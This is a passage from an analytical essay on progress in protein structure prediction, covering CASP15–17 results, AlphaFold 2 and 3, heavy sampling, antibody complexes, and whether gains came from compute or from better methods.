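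AlphaFold 2's self-distillation also relied mostly on predictions, but those came from a network of the same design trained only on experimental structures. A comparable test of SimpleFold would train it only on the 160,000 experimental structures, without predictions from a more specialised program.

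## What have more compute and newer models added since AlphaFold 2?

Most of the gains since 2020 have been in predicting complexes, in which two or more protein chains bind together. Accuracy on complexes jumped in 2022, after DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2 on them. It rose only a little in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 had come out and the leading teams were generating thousands of models per target. Predictions of single proteins have hardly improved because there is little left to gain. Researchers disagree about why progress on the harder problems has slowed too. The most likely reason is that the programs lack information about how particular molecules bind to each other, which extra compute doesn't supply.

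### Single proteins near the ceiling

In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) compared the best models of single proteins from three CASP rounds. The median GDT_TS was already above 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and barely changed in 2024. They think most models now match the experimental structures as closely as errors in the experiments allow.

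The worst predictions have continued to improve. At CASP16 in 2024, AlphaFold 3 had the same median score as ColabFold, a popular server that runs AlphaFold 2, but ColabFold scored more than 10 points lower on seven targets, three of them viral proteins. The best entrant, Yang-Server, beat AlphaFold 3 mainly by making fewer bad predictions, and its team had put most of their effort into alignments.

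Large proteins are still difficult. No model scored 90 or higher on 21 of the scored units, and 18 of those 21 came from targets of 500 residues or more.

### Complexes at CASP15

Within days of AlphaFold 2's release, users found that it could often predict how two proteins bind if they entered both sequences as one chain, separated by a large gap or a flexible linker. According to the protein researcher Carlos Outeiral, this worked because the network had learned to use coevolution between chains as well as within them. DeepMind then released AlphaFold-Multimer, which has a similar design but was trained on protein complexes.

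*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams produced at least one successful model for 37 of the 41 complexes (90%) at CASP15 in 2022, up from 31% at CASP14. A model was successful if it scored above 0.5 on four measures of the interface and the overall structure. The increase reflects both AlphaFold 2's design, which other teams did not have in 2020, and training on complexes, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

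AlphaFold-Multimer did not do well at CASP15 when run with its default settings. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* puts the default version in 31st place, with a summed z-score of 12.3 compared with the winner's 35.4. The best teams all used some version of AlphaFold, so their advantage came from how they used it. Many improved their alignments, but Björn Wallner of Linköping University, who finished at or near the top, used the default alignments and generated far more models.

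### Sampling thousands of models

Researchers score the interface between two chains with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of true contacts that a model reproduces with how far its chains are out of place. A score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, about 0.5 or more is medium quality and above 0.8 is high quality.

Wallner (2023), in *AFsample*, describes a program that works as follows:

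1. It leaves dropout switched on. Dropout randomly disables 10 to 25% of a layer, and programmers normally use it only in training, so that a network learns several ways of solving the same problem. During prediction, it makes the models more varied.
2. It makes about 1,000 models in each of six settings. These differ in the version of the trained network, the use of templates and the number of recycling passes.
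3. It ranks all the models by the network's own confidence and picks the highest.

The confidence score is

confidence = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM

where pTM is the network's estimate of the model's TM-score and ipTM is a similar estimate for how the chains are placed relative to one another.

AFsample made about 6,000 models per target, compared with the default 25, and raised the average DockQ at CASP15 from 0.41 to 0.55. Eight targets improved by more than 0.4, most of them going from wrong to good. Wallner credits the whole gain to sampling because the alignments were identical. However, AFsample did more than repeat the same run, since some of the samples came from an additional set of trained networks.

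For one target, a nanobody (a small antibody fragment) bound to another protein, only five of 6,000 models were of high quality. At that rate, the default 25 runs would have about a 2% chance of producing one, according to the formula given earlier for Rosetta, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A 95% chance would require about 3,600 runs.

AFsample uses about 1,000 times as much compute as the default, partly because of the extra recycling. That is still affordable for a single important target. At up to a minute per model, generating 6,000 models takes at most 100 GPU hours, or about $160 at the 2026 GPU price used earlier for AlphaFold 2's training.

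The returns diminish quickly, though. Johansson-Åkhe and Wallner (2022), in *Improving peptide-protein docking with AlphaFold-Multimer using forced sampling*, used five trained networks to test different numbers of samples on proteins bound to peptides, which are very short chains. Accuracy rose fastest over the first 25 samples per network, or 125 in total. For most settings, it then rose slowly up to 1,000, the most they tested.

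Changing the alignment is another way to get varied models. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* describes versions that give the network 16 or 32 main sequences instead of 508, or hide 15% of the alignment's columns.

### AlphaFold 3, its reproductions and IsoDDE

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts how proteins bind to one another and to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The Pairformer, which replaced the Evoformer, works mainly on the pair representation, after a smaller module processes the alignment. A diffusion network like the one in ESMFold2 replaced the structure module and has no equivariant layers. It starts from a random arrangement of the atoms, and each new arrangement gives a new predicted structure, so the program is well suited to sampling.

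Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3 does better than AlphaFold-Multimer when alignments are shallow. But couteiral argues that AlphaFold 3 changed the architecture and not the paradigm, because it still works mainly by predicting coordinates from coevolution.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code or trained parameters and later released both under restrictive licences. Other teams rebuilt the model within a year. Chai and Protenix were the fastest, and OpenFold followed somewhat later. A group at MIT built Boltz and released everything openly. couteiral writes that AlphaFold 3 kept a lead in overall accuracy but that several reproductions were "90% there", a figure given without a named measure. If a university group could get that close so soon, training compute was probably not the main obstacle to matching AlphaFold 3. The reproductions can't show whether a much larger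 training run would produce something better, because the teams aimed to match an existing design.

IsoDDE, the latest system from Isomorphic Labs, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases, those least like its training data. The company's report gives little information about the architecture. Isomorphic has also hired many computational chemists and may have trained the system on proprietary data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from method rather than data. couteiral calls it "AlphaFold 3.5 in all but name". That seems too dismissive if the doubling holds up in independent tests, since the field improved much less on complexes between CASP15 and CASP16.

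### A small gain at CASP16

CASP16 had 40 complexes, and most groups failed to predict about half of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues used ColabFold's scores to gauge how hard each set of targets was, so that they could compare the round with CASP15. The table gives average DockQ for complexes without antibodies.

| Models | CASP15 | CASP16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ColabFold | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Best group, first-choice models | 0.55 | 0.59 |
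| Best model from any group, targets matched for difficulty | 0.67 | 0.72 |

ColabFold gained as much as the best group, which suggests that the CASP16 targets were easier. On targets matched for difficulty, the best models still improved by 0.05, but this gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). A second analysis compared CASP16 with repeated samples of equally hard CASP15 targets, and very few of these samples had better models than CASP16.

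However, the 2024 version of ColabFold had newer databases and newly trained parameters, so it was not a constant baseline. If these changes made it more accurate, the CASP16 targets were harder than they appear and the real gain was larger.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to AlphaFold 3 and heavier sampling. They worry that CASP is becoming "a competition of scale" in which new methods matter less.

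The organisers tested how much sampling helps by giving every team the same large pool of models, which they could use in a second round of predictions. MassiveFold, a program that extends Wallner's approach, generated about 8,040 models for most targets. Only three groups improved their average DockQ by more than 0.05. The leading teams had already sampled heavily, often with AlphaFold 3, while MassiveFold mostly used the older AlphaFold-Multimer.

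On some targets, a simple idea improved predictions more than generating thousands of samples did. For a complex of the human protein LRRK2, the Yang laboratory entered only the 154 residues around its partner's binding site. This gave a DockQ above 0.75, compared with about 0.4 when the laboratory entered the whole protein. AlphaFold's models of another target, a bacterial toxin made of two identical chains, scored close to zero. The PDB held a related pair with a very similar interface, but AlphaFold could not use that interface because it takes templates only from single chains. The three best entries scored up to 0.56, and all came from teams that used docking, a technique that fits separate structures together.

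CASP16 also included a test meant to separate the effect of alignments from the rest of each team's method. Eleven groups submitted extra models made with ColabFold's alignments. Most of them beat ColabFold when using the same alignments, and did better still with their own. But this further gain may partly reflect more sampling. One group, PEZYFoldings, made 1,000 to 2,000 models per target with its usual method but only five for this test.

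### Antibodies and the problem of choosing

The limits of sampling are clearest for antibodies, because they share no evolutionary history with the molecules they bind. AlphaFold 3's good published results on antibodies depended on extensive sampling, but the public server's CASP16 entry used only five models per target. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the program with 1,000 random seeds for each of the eight antibody and nanobody targets, producing 5,000 models per target. They then searched three pools of models for good ones, defined as those with a DockQ of at least 0.49.

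| Pool | Models per target | Targets with a good model in the pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MassiveFold | about 8,000 | 2 of 8 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 8 |
| All CASP16 entries | about 370 | 6 of 8 |

When Zhang and colleagues chose one AlphaFold 3 model per target by its ipTM, they got a good model for only two targets. They missed three targets because they failed to select a good model that AlphaFold 3 had produced, and another three because sampling never produced one. The pool of CASP16 entries was small, but each team had already picked its entries from a larger number of its own models.

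For one nanobody target, none of the three pools contained even an acceptable model. The nanobody touches only a small patch of its partner, but the programs tended to predict larger interfaces.

Wallner's results also got worse, falling from acceptable models for five antibody targets at CASP15 to only one at CASP16, though at CASP16 he used an improved version of the same method. ColabFold's average on antibodies fell too, from 0.21 to 0.05, so the new targets were harder.

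The winner on antibodies, a group called kozakovvajda, produced acceptable models for five of the eight targets. It used AlphaFold to predict the separate proteins but did not rely on it to find the interface between them. Instead, the group generated billions of ways of fitting the proteins together, selected the most promising with a physics-based energy function, and refined those with molecular dynamics and AlphaFold-Multimer. It then ranked the results by AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence scores. The method therefore also depends on a lot of sampling, but each attempt takes little compute. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much of the success came from the physics.

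Choosing well is difficult for other complexes too. Each team names one of its five models as its first choice, so a random choice would be the best of the five 20% of the time. AlphaFold 3's first choice was the best for 25% of targets, and most leading groups managed less than 40%. PEZYFoldings reached 58%. It had retrained AlphaFold 2 as a refiner that takes a finished model and adjusts it. The adjusted models were no more accurate, but their confidence scores were more reliable, so the group combined the old and new scores:

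final = original × (1 − s) + refined × s

Here s is the similarity between the original and adjusted models, from 0 to 1. If the original confidence is 80, the refiner's is 60 and s is 0.9, the final score is 62. The refiner's confidence therefore gets the most weight when the refiner has hardly changed the model.

Selecting the best model works much better for single proteins than for interfaces between chains. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes a new challenge to pick the five best models from MassiveFold's thousands. For single proteins whose models varied widely, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that choosing by AlphaFold 2's own confidence gave models a median of only about 0.02 lDDT worse than the best available. For interfaces, comparing each model with all the others gave results about 0.1 worse than the best available on a similar scale,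 and the best entrant did slightly worse than that.

General-purpose AI agents also have trouble picking out their best predictions. According to a machine-written summary of Zheng (2026), coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* predicted structures reasonably well if they could search sequence and structure databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

### First results from CASP17

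The organisers focused CASP17 on areas where deep learning had fallen short, including antibodies, very large proteins and proteins with few relatives. In the first stage, they also withheld the stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain in a complex). At CASP16, more than half the leading groups had improved their average DockQ by over 0.05 after learning the stoichiometry.

When the conference opened on 30 November 2026, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported several first places for EnsembleFold, a system from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin (Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). EnsembleFold ranked first overall on single proteins and on complexes, including immune complexes. It also ranked first in predicting stoichiometry and in estimating the accuracy of models of complexes.

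EnsembleFold gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their models. The team adapted it to Tianhe, a supercomputer capable of about 10¹⁸ operations per second. This is much the same approach that worked at CASP16, with more care over alignments, more samples and better selection. Mao and Yang, who got their information from the supercomputing centre, give rankings but no scores. Ranking first among the entrants doesn't show whether accuracy has started rising again.

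### Why have the gains slowed?

Experimental error explains most of the slowdown in progress for single proteins, but not for complexes. At CASP16, the best models of complexes had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the limit set by experimental error is probably higher.

ESMFold2's accuracy improved as its language model received more training compute. couteiral argues that compute can't be the main limit because AlphaFold 2 was so cheap to train, but this shows only that companies could afford larger runs, not that larger runs wouldn't help. A better argument for the same conclusion is that Isomorphic Labs has raised over $2.5 billion and could have paid for a far larger run if it expected one to solve the problem. The evidence is clearer for compute used at prediction time, where a thousandfold increase raised AFsample's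 average DockQ by 0.14. For some antibody targets, every large pool of models failed.

**Scarce structures.** Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that no other category has as much training data as single proteins. couteiral doubts that data is the bottleneck, given how much money the companies have, and says that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, doubts it too. But at the $100,000 per structure that Jumper quotes, $2.5 billion would buy 25,000 structures, about a tenth of what the PDB already holds.

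couteiral's explanation is that little more can be gained from coevolution. The signal is strong within a protein, slightly weaker between proteins that have long interacted, weaker still between proteins and DNA, and essentially absent between a protein and a drug.

The CASP16 results largely fit this pattern. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* classes over 30% of all the complexes as highly difficult, especially those with new interfaces and no coevolution or templates to guide the programs. Five of the eight antibody targets were among the difficult ones. More varied sequences also helped more with interfaces between different proteins than with those between identical copies.

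Two complexes, each made of a viral and a human protein, are a partial exception. Such pairs usually have little shared evolutionary history, yet good models reached a DockQ of about 0.5 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the viral proteins bind to surfaces that other human proteins also bind to, so related examples may have been available to the programs.

Designed proteins are a more serious objection because they have no evolutionary history. Using AlphaFold to filter out designs unlikely to fold raised success rates roughly tenfold. AlphaFold 3 also helps identify successful antibody designs. In one study, a randomly chosen success had a better confidence score than a randomly chosen failure 86% of the time (an AUROC of 0.86).

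couteiral's answer is that prediction requires both a search for possible shapes and a way of scoring them. AlphaFold has learned to score shapes well, and designers choose simple, stable folds that are easy to find. Coevolution is needed mainly to guide the search when the protein is less cooperative. This is plausible, and it fits kozakovvajda's success with a separate search. But it also means that the networks have learned more than protein genealogy, and that a better search might achieve a lot without any new source of information. AlphaFold 3's failures to choose the right antibody model show that its scoring has limits too.

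Some failures suggest that the programs reproduce training examples instead of modelling how molecules interact. In one experiment that couteiral describes, researchers altered CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. They changed every residue in the binding pocket to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still put ATP in its original position. When the researchers used bulky phenylalanines instead, the programs still put ATP there, overlapping other atoms.

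These programs have to put the ATP somewhere, so the glycine result alone might not be a serious fault. The phenylalanine result is hard to explain unless they mainly matched the enzyme to examples in their training data and reproduced ATP's usual position. A later version, Boltz-2, can use a physical force field to avoid such collisions between atoms, but it still puts molecules into pockets made only of glycine.

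CASP16's results on drug-like molecules are weaker evidence of the same problem. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, outperformed every entrant and placed about half the molecules within roughly 1 Å of their true positions. But the proteins were well-known drug targets, and the PDB already contained related complexes for many of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply on new kinds of complex.

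A shortage of varied structures would explain memorisation as well as couteiral's explanation does. The two explanations overlap, since more structures could supply the information that coevolution doesn't, and couteiral himself recommends large new datasets as well as more physics.

OpenBind, a British project, may help show whether the main limit is scarce data or the method. It plans to determine 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules within five years, about twice the number of structures now in the PDB, and to measure how strongly each molecule binds. If training on these structures enables programs with today's designs to handle unfamiliar drugs and altered pockets, scarce data was the main limit. If the programs still place ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine, they probably need a different method.

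## Can the shares of methods and compute be measured?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) made the only published attempt to measure compute's share of the progress. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, they found that computing power explained 87% of the variation in accuracy among five structure prediction programs. But the programs that used more compute also had better methods, so the figure doesn't isolate compute's contribution. In an appendix, they varied only the compute used by a single program, and its accuracy hardly changed. Separating the contributions of methods and compute would require at least one training run that nobody seems to have done, and even then part of the gain would be due to both jointly.

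### A line through five programs

Thompson's group at MIT studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein structure prediction. They began with an equation that economists use for output:

Y = A L^α K^β IT^γ

Here L is labour, K is ordinary capital, IT is computing power, and A is everything else, including better algorithms. Labour and ordinary capital had changed little in these fields compared with computing power. That left IT and A, of which they could measure only IT. In each field they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

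Proteins gave them the most trouble, because hardly anyone had reported how much compute they used. Thompson and colleagues went through every publication from CASP7 to CASP13, about 200 papers, and ended up with figures for five systems, including the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. If a paper described only the hardware and running time, they estimated the compute from those. The fitted line was

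GDT_TS = 1.11 + 6.69 × log₁₀(compute)

with compute in billions of operations. They put AlphaFold 2 at 12.2 trillion of these units, for which the line gives a score of about 89. They list its actual score as 92. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 6.69 more points, and the fit had an R² of 0.87.

### The case for reading it causally

Thompson and colleagues knew that two quantities can rise together without one causing the other. Their main argument for causation is that engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy computers. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson adds that NOAA's forecasts improved sharply when it got a bigger computer. He and his colleagues also argue that organisations would not have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for computers that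 did not help.

Both arguments are stronger for weather forecasting than for protein structure prediction, because Thompson and colleagues had too little data on how much compute protein researchers used, and AlphaFold 2's final training run used little compute.

They also ran a statistical check called first differences. Instead of comparing scores with compute, it compares the *change* in score from one observation to the next with the change in compute, which removes a steady trend that both might share. For proteins the slope rose slightly, to 7.46 points per tenfold increase. The check had a very different effect in the other fields:

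| Field | Observations in main fit | R², main fit | R², first differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 31 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Go | 104 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Protein structure | 5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The fit improved only for proteins, and I would not treat that as strong evidence, because five programs give only four changes from one to the next.

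One of those changes is the step to AlphaFold 2, where the method and the compute changed together, so first differences can't separate their effects. The year explained only 16% of the variation in compute among the five programs, so a shared time trend was not the main concern.

### What five points can support

The standard error of the slope is 1.47. With five data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase, so even the size of the correlation is poorly known.

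AlphaFold 2 also has a large influence on the line. In an invented example, four programs use 10⁹, 10⁹, 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ units of compute and score 60, 66, 60 and 66, so compute makes no difference among them. If a fifth program uses 10¹³ units and scores 92, the line through all five rises by 7.5 points per tenfold increase in compute and has an R² of 0.86, much like the published result. Thompson and colleagues report no fit without AlphaFold 2, so readers can't tell how much of a trend the other four programs show.

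The compute figure for the first AlphaFold is a guess. Thompson and colleagues multiplied the figure for ProSPr, an academic imitation of AlphaFold's distance network, by four. They warn that this might not account for AlphaFold's much larger training effort and its averaging over several networks. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* grades compute estimates as "speculative" if they could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction, and that grade seems about right for this one. In the invented example, a 31-fold increase in the compute of one program that used 10¹⁰ units and scored 66 lowers R² from 0.86 to 0.70.

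The scores also don't match their description. Thompson and colleagues write that they used free-modelling results, but 92 is AlphaFold 2's median over all targets, and its free-modelling median was 87. Their starting score for 2015, about 65, is also far above the best team's score of about 40 on free-modelling targets in 2016. If the scores do cover all targets, they understate the rise on free-modelling targets, because they include proteins with templates, on which older programs already did fairly well.

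The paper also gives three different ranges for compute. The smallest and largest figures in the text are about 29,000-fold apart, but other passages put the range at 58,000-fold and 100,000-fold. The discrepancy makes little difference because the scale is logarithmic. The line predicts a rise of 30 points over the smallest range and 33 over the largest.

A new study could include more programs. Epoch AI's database has compute estimates for 163 of its 361 biology models, although many of those models don't predict structures. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval, but newer programs would still tend to have both better designs and more compute.

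A recent comparison of antibody predictions has the same weakness. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), which introduced OpenDDE, plots the accuracy of six systems, including AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2, against their estimated training compute. Accuracy rises with compute, and the paper announces an "era of scaling". But the systems also differ in architecture, data and training, and the paper acknowledges that these differences probably affect each system's position on the plot. It estimates compute by multiplying training data by *trainable* parameters, which, taken literally, leaves out ESMFold2's language model because its parameters stayed fixed during training.

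### Why R² is not a share of the credit

R² compares the scatter of the scores around the fitted line with their scatter around the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 0.87 means that knowing a program's compute removes 87% of the squared error in predicting its score. It doesn't show that compute caused 87% of the improvement. Suppose each new program has a better design that adds 8 points, and its developers also use ten times as much compute, which has no effect. A line fitted to compute would still rise by 8 points per tenfold increase, with an R² of 1. A line fitted to design quality would also have an R² of 1, so the two "shares" would add up to 200%.

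The slope has the same problem. If compute itself adds β points per tenfold increase, and improvements in method and data that come with it add another δ, the regression estimates their sum:

estimated slope = β + δ

Thompson and colleagues don't measure methods or data, so they can't separate β from δ. The alignments of 2020 also drew on far more sequences than those of 2015, and the 6.69 points include the effect of those extra sequences.

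They partly accept this, attributing half or more of all improvement in their conclusion to computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". Thompson told MIT News that nobody simply puts an old program on a faster computer, and that users constantly have to redesign their algorithms to exploit 10 or 100 times more power. If "computing power" includes the redesign, the 87% is compatible with methods having produced most of the improvement.

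Thompson has also made a narrower claim. In an undated podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the host paraphrases him as saying that DeepMind had 1,000 times more compute than the academics and that this made all the difference. The gap between the final training runs was much smaller. AlphaFold 2 used 128 TPU cores for eleven days, or about 1,400 core-days, and in the talk transcribed by InfoCaptor, Jumper equates one core with roughly one GPU. trRosetta, the network behind the runner-up's CASP14 entries, took about 45 GPU-days, so AlphaFold 2 used roughly 30 times as much compute. DeepMind may have had a thousandfold advantage in total computing resources, but it has not published figures that would show this.

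### More compute with the same method

The paper's most useful evidence is in its appendix. The Rosetta@home group had run the same program with increasing amounts of compute, making more models for each protein, and Thompson and colleagues fitted lines to the results. Because the method stayed fixed, the slope measures the effect of compute alone.

The appendix text gives gains of 3% to 8% per tenfold increase in compute, but the coefficients in the accompanying table are 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points on the usual 100-point scale. The table is almost certainly right. Its other statistics imply that the group varied compute by a few hundredfold. Coefficients ten times larger would imply a range of only about twofold, which is too narrow to be worth testing.

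The next table applies each slope to the 29,000-fold increase in compute from the main analysis, which is 4.46 tenfold steps.

| Analysis | GDT_TS points per tenfold increase | R² | Predicted gain from 29,000 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five different programs | 6.69 | 0.87 | 30 points |
| Rosetta, free-modelling targets | 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.3 points |
| Rosetta, intermediate targets | 0.8 | 0.84 | 3.6 points |
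| Rosetta, template-based targets | 0.6 | 0.97 | 2.7 points |

In the regression, compute explains 97% of the variation on template-based targets, yet a 29,000-fold increase in compute would add less than three points. Thompson and colleagues note that the high R² is unsurprising because nothing else was changing. The same caution applies to the 87% figure.

Applying Rosetta's slopes to the five programs would understate compute's share of the 6.69 points, putting it between 4% and 12% and attributing the rest to better methods and data. Rosetta used its extra compute for sampling, while most of AlphaFold 2's went into training, and a network can learn things in training that no number of random searches would supply. The experiment shows that faster computers would not have brought Rosetta to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but it does not show how much more training would have improved a neural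 network.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers who study language models use compute-equivalent gain to express improvements in methods in terms of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) traces the concept to Davidson and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where a new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the performance the old method reaches with compute C. If a new method needs 10²⁰ operations to match what its predecessor did with 10²¹, the gain is 10.

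The gain can depend on where one measures it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which has nothing to do with the Rosetta program, uses a simple model in which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

An innovation that raises b adds the same number of points at every scale, while one that raises k adds more points as compute grows. Suppose an old and a new method both score 40 with 10¹⁸ operations, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to the old method's score and 8 to the new one's. With 10²⁰ operations, the new method scores 56, and the old one would need 16 times as much compute to match it. When the same two methods are compared at 10²² operations, the new one scores 72, and the old one would need 250 times as much compute to match it.

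For AlphaFold 2 and its predecessor, the evidence gives only a rough lower limit on how much better methods reduced the compute needed. OpenFold, Ahdritz and colleagues' reproduction of AlphaFold 2, reached an lDDT of about 0.81 after 1,500 GPU hours, or 62 GPU-days. The first AlphaFold needed about 160 GPU-days on older, slower chips to reach 0.62. The two perhaps used similar amounts of compute, so the reduction was at least about a factor of one, meaning no saving. It was probably much larger, since OpenFold would have passed 0.62 well before 1,500 GPU hours.

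The gain from better methods may be impossible to express as a multiple of compute at AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy. If the old design levels off below that accuracy, no amount of compute will get it there. Even if Rosetta gained 0.8 points with every tenfold increase in compute, it would need about 10³⁷ times as much compute to gain 30 points.

### Two methods, two levels of compute

A more direct approach is to test an old and a new method at both low and high compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses this approach to classify innovations in language models. It calls an innovation compute-independent if it already helps a lot at low compute, and compute-dependent if it has little effect or even hurts at low compute but helps at high compute.

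Chess has had experiments of this kind. Thompson and colleagues cite one estimate that a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Old programs also play much better on modern machines. For structure prediction, three of the four combinations have rough values, here as lDDT:

| | Roughly the first AlphaFold's compute | AlphaFold 2's full compute |
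| --- | --- | --- |
| First AlphaFold's design | 0.62 (CASP13 targets) | No experiment |
| AlphaFold 2's design | about 0.81 (CAMEO targets) | about 0.90 (CAMEO targets) |

The value for AlphaFold 2's design at full compute is the best supported, because a second team reproduced the result. On 90 CASP15 domains, *OpenProteinSet* reports a mean GDT_TS of 73.8 for the retrained network and 74.6 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error.

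The 0.81 comes from a run that also trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions, but the figure is probably sound, because the short run on 10,000 chains did as well without them.

If the three scores were comparable, the total gain would be 0.28. Changing the method first adds 0.19, and then raising the compute adds 0.09, which gives method 68% of the credit. Raising the compute first would give a different answer, and how different depends on the missing value. The gap between the two answers is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both change:

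interaction = both changed − method only − compute only + neither

The next table tries three assumptions about the missing value.

| Assumed lDDT, first AlphaFold's design with full compute | Interaction | Method's share, changing method first | Method's share, changing compute first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 (compute does nothing) | 0.09 | 68% | 100% | 84% |
| 0.65 | 0.06 | 68% | 89% | 79% |
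| 0.71 (compute helps both designs equally) | 0 | 68% | 68% | 68% |

In the middle row, 0.06 of the gain required both the new design and the extra compute, so there is no factual basis for assigning it to either one alone.

A common compromise is to average each input's contribution over the possible orders of adding the inputs. The resulting shares are called Shapley values, a term from game theory. With two inputs, this method splits their interaction equally between them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values to divide the progress in image classification and found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as more compute. The equal split is a convention, and a different rule would give different shares from the same experiments.

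The protein percentages are much less certain than they look in the table. CASP13's targets were harder than CAMEO's, so the first AlphaFold's 0.62 is too low for a fair comparison. If it would have scored 0.70 on the CAMEO proteins, the share credited to method when method is changed first drops from 68% to 55%. OpenFold also had newer structures and sequence databases, so the method share includes some of the effect of better data.

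The history of the field suggests that methods and compute interacted strongly. Residual blocks, for example, made deeper networks worth the extra computation. Jumper makes a similar point about AlphaFold 2 in his talk, saying that replacing the older convolutional networks with a transformer left accuracy "about the same" and that the real change came after many more ideas and experiments. He describes research as amplifying both data and compute. If so, a better method makes compute more valuable, and part of the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

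### Experiments that would fill the gap

The missing experiment is to train the first AlphaFold's residual network with AlphaFold 2's compute. trRosetta, which was about as accurate, would be a practical substitute. Researchers would have to train it at several sizes, because training a small network for longer would probably be a poor use of the compute. If accuracy levelled off early as compute increased, most of AlphaFold 2's gain depended on its new design. If accuracy kept rising, compute contributed more than the ablations and OpenFold's early results suggest.

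AlphaFold 2's design also needs training runs planned for low compute. The 0.81 was measured partway through a long run, and a team that planned to stop at 1,500 hours could have adjusted the training schedule and perhaps done better. Both designs should be trained on the same structures, given the same alignments and tested on the same proteins. Repeating everything with the sequence databases of 2012 would add data as a third factor and increase the four combinations to eight.

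None of this would be very expensive. Training the old design with the same compute as AlphaFold 2's final run would cost about $80,000 at the 2026 price used earlier, plus the cost of the alignments.

These experiments would still leave out the compute spent on ideas that didn't work, which Jumper describes in his talk as the real cost.

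## What does this case say about AI in other sciences?

AlphaFold 2's final training run cost little enough that many other fields could afford a similar one, but few of them have comparable data. RNA structure prediction is the closest comparison. It has similar scores and blind tests but far fewer known structures, and networks much like AlphaFold's have usually done no better than older methods. General-purpose AI agents also depend heavily on known structures. They predict protein structures fairly well when they can look up related ones and very badly when they can't. The main lesson for forecasters is that predictions based on compute trends would have missed the 2020 jump in accuracy.

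### What made proteins a suitable problem

Protein researchers had four advantages. Laboratories had been depositing structures in the PDB since the 1970s, at a total cost that no AI company would have paid. Evolutionarily related sequences were a second, much larger source of information. The GDT_TS score gave every team the same measure to improve, and CASP's blind test exposed methods that worked only on proteins whose structures were already known.

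The second source is probably the hardest to find in other sciences, which is why the OpenFold team warned that AlphaFold 2's ability to learn from few structures might not carry over to other problems.

In talks since AlphaFold 2, Demis Hassabis has described a problem suited to AI as one with an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a fast, accurate simulator. The board game Go meets the last condition through simulation, because a program can play itself, while protein structure prediction meets it through data. Jumper puts more weight on research, which he says can get much more out of the same data.

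Sceptics answer that such problems are rare and that a clear measure can be the wrong one. In 2023, DeepMind's materials program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. GNoME had data, a simulator and a clear score, so it met Hassabis's criteria. But the score was based on calculated stability, which doesn't establish whether anyone can make a material or whether it would be useful.

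### RNA: similar networks, few structures

RNA is a chain of four standard kinds of nucleotides. The chain folds back on itself as its bases pair up, mostly in Watson–Crick combinations. The pairs form short double helices, which then pack together in three dimensions.

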